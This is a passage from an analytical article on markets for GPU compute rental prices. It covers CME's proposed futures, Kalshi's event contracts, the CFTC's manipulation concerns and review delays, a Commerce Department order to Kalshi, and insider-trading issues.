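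The price of a future is roughly the rent that traders expect on average, but it doesn't show how sure they are. The price would be about $2.50 whether traders were nearly certain of $2.50 or saw an even chance of $2 or $3. An event contract on a rent above $2.75 would cost almost nothing in the first case and about 50 cents in the second. However, a future gives the average directly, while estimating it from event contracts requires a guess about rents beyond the highest and lowest strikes.

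Futures on many commodities are poor forecasts because traders can store the goods. If a metal costs $100 today and a year's storage and interest cost $5, the one-year future has to be near $105, whatever people expect. If the future were priced at $120, a trader could buy the metal, store it, sell the future and earn a safe $15. Computing time can't be stored because, as 杨 notes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, an hour that a GPU stands idle is lost. Nobody can buy August's hours and deliver them in December, so December's price can move freely with expectations.

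It can also differ from them:

futures price = expected rent + risk premium.

The premium is negative if sellers are more anxious to hedge than buyers. A cloud company with large debts might accept $2.40 for a month when everyone expects the price to be $2.50. Forecasters will not know how large this premium is until the futures have traded for some time.

CME's design should suit long-range forecasts better than Kalshi's. CME plans to list contracts for 36 consecutive months, while Kalshi's extended up to a year ahead. Futures traders put down only a deposit and settle gains and losses daily, so they tie up less money than someone who pays for an event contract in full. CME's trading fee for non-members is $5.50 per contract, or 0.75 cents per GPU-hour, which is too small to distort the price much. According to 杨, Silicon Data already publishes forward curves of up to 36 months, and a futures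 market would let people trade against such estimates. The distant months may attract few traders, though, as long-dated contracts often do.

### The Commission's review

On 19 August the Commission asked the public whether and how exchanges should list such contracts. Its chairman, Michael Selig, cast the only recorded vote. He supports the idea in principle and said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute", as Larsen and colleagues report. Comments were due on 20 October, two weeks after CME's planned launch.

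US law lets an exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the settlement price of a cash-settled contract must therefore be reliable, public and timely, and must come from a liquid market that is itself hard to manipulate. The Commission doubted that compute meets this standard yet. It believed that most spending on compute takes place under private agreements, that a few large participants may have considerable power over prices, and that prices vary widely between providers, regions and types of contract. It asked whether any existing index would qualify, and whether people should trade on a price calculated from data that the Commission may be unable to check.

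The Commission was concerned that a provider could move an index by changing its advertised price, by shifting its GPUs towards or away from a marketplace whose prices count, or by making or withholding deals during the hours when the index company collects data. An index that includes advertised prices is more exposed to the first method. Indexes based on completed transactions are more exposed to the other two, and Ornn says its index is of this kind.

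A provider whose advertised price has a weight of 20 per cent in an index could raise the index by 10 cents by raising that price by 50 cents. It would earn $73 on each future it holds, or $730,000 on 10,000 futures. Normally it would lose customers, but in the shortage of early 2026, when on-demand H100s were sold out, a provider with nothing left to rent could have raised its price at almost no cost. Position limits would reduce the temptation. An exchange needs to estimate how much compute is available in order to set them, and the Commission asked how to do that.

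Event contracts are more sensitive than futures to small distortions when the index is close to a strike. A one-cent change can decide whether an event contract pays a dollar or nothing, while it moves a future by $7.30, or 0.4 per cent of its value when the index is at $2.50. The small size of Kalshi's contracts has probably protected them so far. The compute contracts open there in late July could together have paid out only about half a million dollars.

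In August CME's chief, Terrence Duffy, questioned the "long review" holding his company back when its rival Kalshi was already trading a similar product, as Bautzer reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). CME had already sued the Commission in June for letting Kalshi list perpetual contracts (futures without an expiry date) on bitcoin, according to Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval*.

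Duffy has a point, because the rule against easily manipulated contracts applies to every exchange the Commission regulates, and Kalshi's contracts also depend on a private company's index. But the Commission still has reason to be stricter with futures, because a futures trader can lose much more than the deposit, while a buyer on Kalshi can lose only the purchase price. A successful futures market would also be large enough to make manipulation worthwhile.

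Part of the difference may be procedural. An exchange can either certify for itself that a new contract complies with the law, which takes very little time, or ask the Commission for approval, which can take 45 days under the Commission's rules. The dates suggest that CME asked for approval, since 45 days from its announcement on 11 August is 25 September. *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that on 21 September the Commission told CME that the futures raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review by another 45 days, to 9 November. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new kind of market.

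The CFTC received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Ornn asked the Commission to apply existing law flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). The policy group of Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading platform, wanted perpetual contracts on compute, with standards for indexes and surveillance (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*). Perpetuals would be of little use to forecasters because they have no expiry date, so their price follows the current index and gives no forecast for any particular month.

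Kalshi argued for separate H100, H200 and B200 contracts rather than a universal unit of compute, as Bulusu reports in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (2026). A universal unit would bring all traders into one market, but someone would have to decide how many H100-hours equal one B200-hour. The autumn's prices support Kalshi's view, because B200 rents rose steeply while H100 rents held steady at least until mid-October, so any fixed ratio would soon have been wrong.

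The Commission did not approve the futures on 9 November. The Financial Times reported that it had decided to extend the review by at least another 60 days but had not announced this. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (金融界, 2026) relays the report and lists the Commission's main worries as opaque rental prices and possible manipulation by the few companies that dominate supply. A 60-day extension from 9 November would last until 8 January 2027, so trading is unlikely to start before then. The Commission had also asked CME to agree to a further delay, which is consistent with its rule that a second extension needs the exchange's consent.

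### The order to Kalshi

While the Commission was still collecting comments, the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Kalshi to scrap its AI price tracker. *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 15 September, says the order was over national security concerns and also describes the product as compute futures.

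Kalshi had no compute futures in CME's sense. The order was probably aimed at the forward curves Kalshi launched in July, which fit both descriptions because they track prices and extend into the future. It is less clear whether the order also covered the event contracts Kalshi used to calculate the curves. Kalshi's October submission to the Commission shows that it still wanted a compute market, but not that its contracts were still open.

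If the contracts still trade, removing the curve hides very little, because anyone can rebuild it from their prices in a few minutes. If the contracts are gone too, the public has lost one of its few money-backed forecasts of GPU rents. Current rents have stayed public either way, and EconoTimes was still publishing them for four Nvidia chips in late November.

The legal basis of the order is also unclear. The CFTC, not the Commerce Department, regulates Kalshi's contracts. Commerce administers export controls, but these generally exempt information that is already public, and a curve calculated from public prices would seem to qualify. The department also has powers over foreign technology in American supply chains, but these are no easier to apply to an American exchange's website. Commerce may have issued a formal order under some other power, or it may have made a demand that Kalshi could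 have contested in court.

It is also unclear how the order fits the administration's policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access to compute. The Commission cited that plan in August, four weeks before Semafor's report. But it had also asked what warnings customers should get about a "geopolitically sensitive commodity", so officials already knew of the concern.

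### Does a public price reveal too much?

Supporters of a public price argue that secrecy is expensive. In CME Group's launch announcement (2026), Li says that two companies buying identical GPU capacity could pay "wildly different prices" without knowing which had the better deal. Lenders who accept GPUs as collateral could also use futures to protect themselves against a fall in the GPUs' value. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, argues that this protection would lower the cost of capital and make AI companies more competitive (Kutler, 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). Wilson would profit from the futures because DRW backs Silicon Data, but his argument is sound, since a lender who can insure against falling rents can charge less for a loan.

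The argument for secrecy also rests on what prices reveal. The Commission, quoting a paper by the economist Federico Bandi, says that compute futures would allow markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". CME likewise promises a view of future AI spending. A foreign government could also use that information. It might infer a coming shortage of American compute from a sharp rise in the price for next spring, or infer from a fall after new export controls that chips meant for abroad were being sold at home.

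A price is an ambiguous signal, however. For small changes,

change in price ≈ (shift in demand − shift in supply) ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply),

where an elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity responds to a 1 per cent change in price. Suppose supply cannot respond within a month and demand has an elasticity of 0.5. A 5 per cent increase in demand then raises the rent by 10 per cent, but so does a 5 per cent loss of supply. An observer who sees only the rent cannot distinguish a large new training run from a power failure at a data centre. If supply and demand both double, the rent does not change at all, so it is no guide to how much compute a country has.

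Other public sources reveal far more about that quantity. Nvidia publishes its sales every quarter, cloud companies publish their capital spending, and Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centres. Oil also matters to national security, and its price has been public for decades.

The security argument is stronger for detailed forecasts than for a national average of today's rents. A developer that planned to rent 100,000 B200s for three months and hedged the whole cost on CME would need 300,000 futures, all in three consecutive months. The effect on those months' prices could reveal the plan, and prices for individual regions would reveal more. A developer can avoid this by renting privately on a long contract, as most do now. I think a curve of monthly national averages reveals little that a competent foreign analyst could not learn elsewhere, though the administration may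 have had intelligence that it could not publish.

### Insiders

The people with the best information about future rents work for AI laboratories, cloud companies and chipmakers. A cloud engineer may know months ahead that a large data centre will open late. If the engineer buys contracts that pay out when rents rise, the market's forecast improves, but the people who sold the contracts lose money.

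A standard model of market-making shows how large that cost can be. Suppose an event contract has an even chance of paying $1, a fraction *m* of traders already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer must then charge buyers (1 + *m*) ÷ 2 dollars and pay sellers (1 − *m*) ÷ 2 dollars to break even.

| Share of insiders | Price to buy | Price to sell | Average loss of an uninformed trader |
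|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 cents |
| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents |
| 30% | 65 cents | 35 cents | 15 cents |

If half of the uninformed traders leave a market where 10 per cent were insiders, the insiders' share rises to 18 per cent and the gap between the two prices widens from 10 to 18 cents, which may drive out more traders. In a market as small as Kalshi's for compute, a few departures could stop trading in some contracts. But if the insiders leave instead, the remaining traders may do little more than copy the index, as they seem to have done in Kalshi's early B200 markets.

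The law treats a company's use of its own information differently from the use of information taken from it. An oil producer may generally use knowledge of its own output to hedge in the futures market, and a cloud company could do the same with its GPUs. An employee who bets using an employer's secrets may be committing an offence. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, lists the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty of trust among the offences the Commission can pursue on prediction markets, along with fraud, manipulation and prearranged trades.

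Kalshi is stricter because its ban on trading with material non-public information can exclude even a cloud company that wants to hedge. It also announced in June that users would have to verify their employer before trading in certain markets (Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets*). If cloud companies and AI developers trade CME's futures, the prices of those futures could therefore reflect information that Kalshi's prices cannot.

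Some insiders can directly influence the outcome in compute markets, unlike in markets on an election or a court ruling. If a manager knows that a company will raise its rents in March, that is useful information. But if the manager raises them because the company holds futures, this only makes the forecast come true, and the price misleads anyone who takes it for a sign of scarcity. The two cases can look identical from outside, so an exchange would need the providers' own records to tell them apart. The Commission has asked whether exchanges should have to obtain those records.
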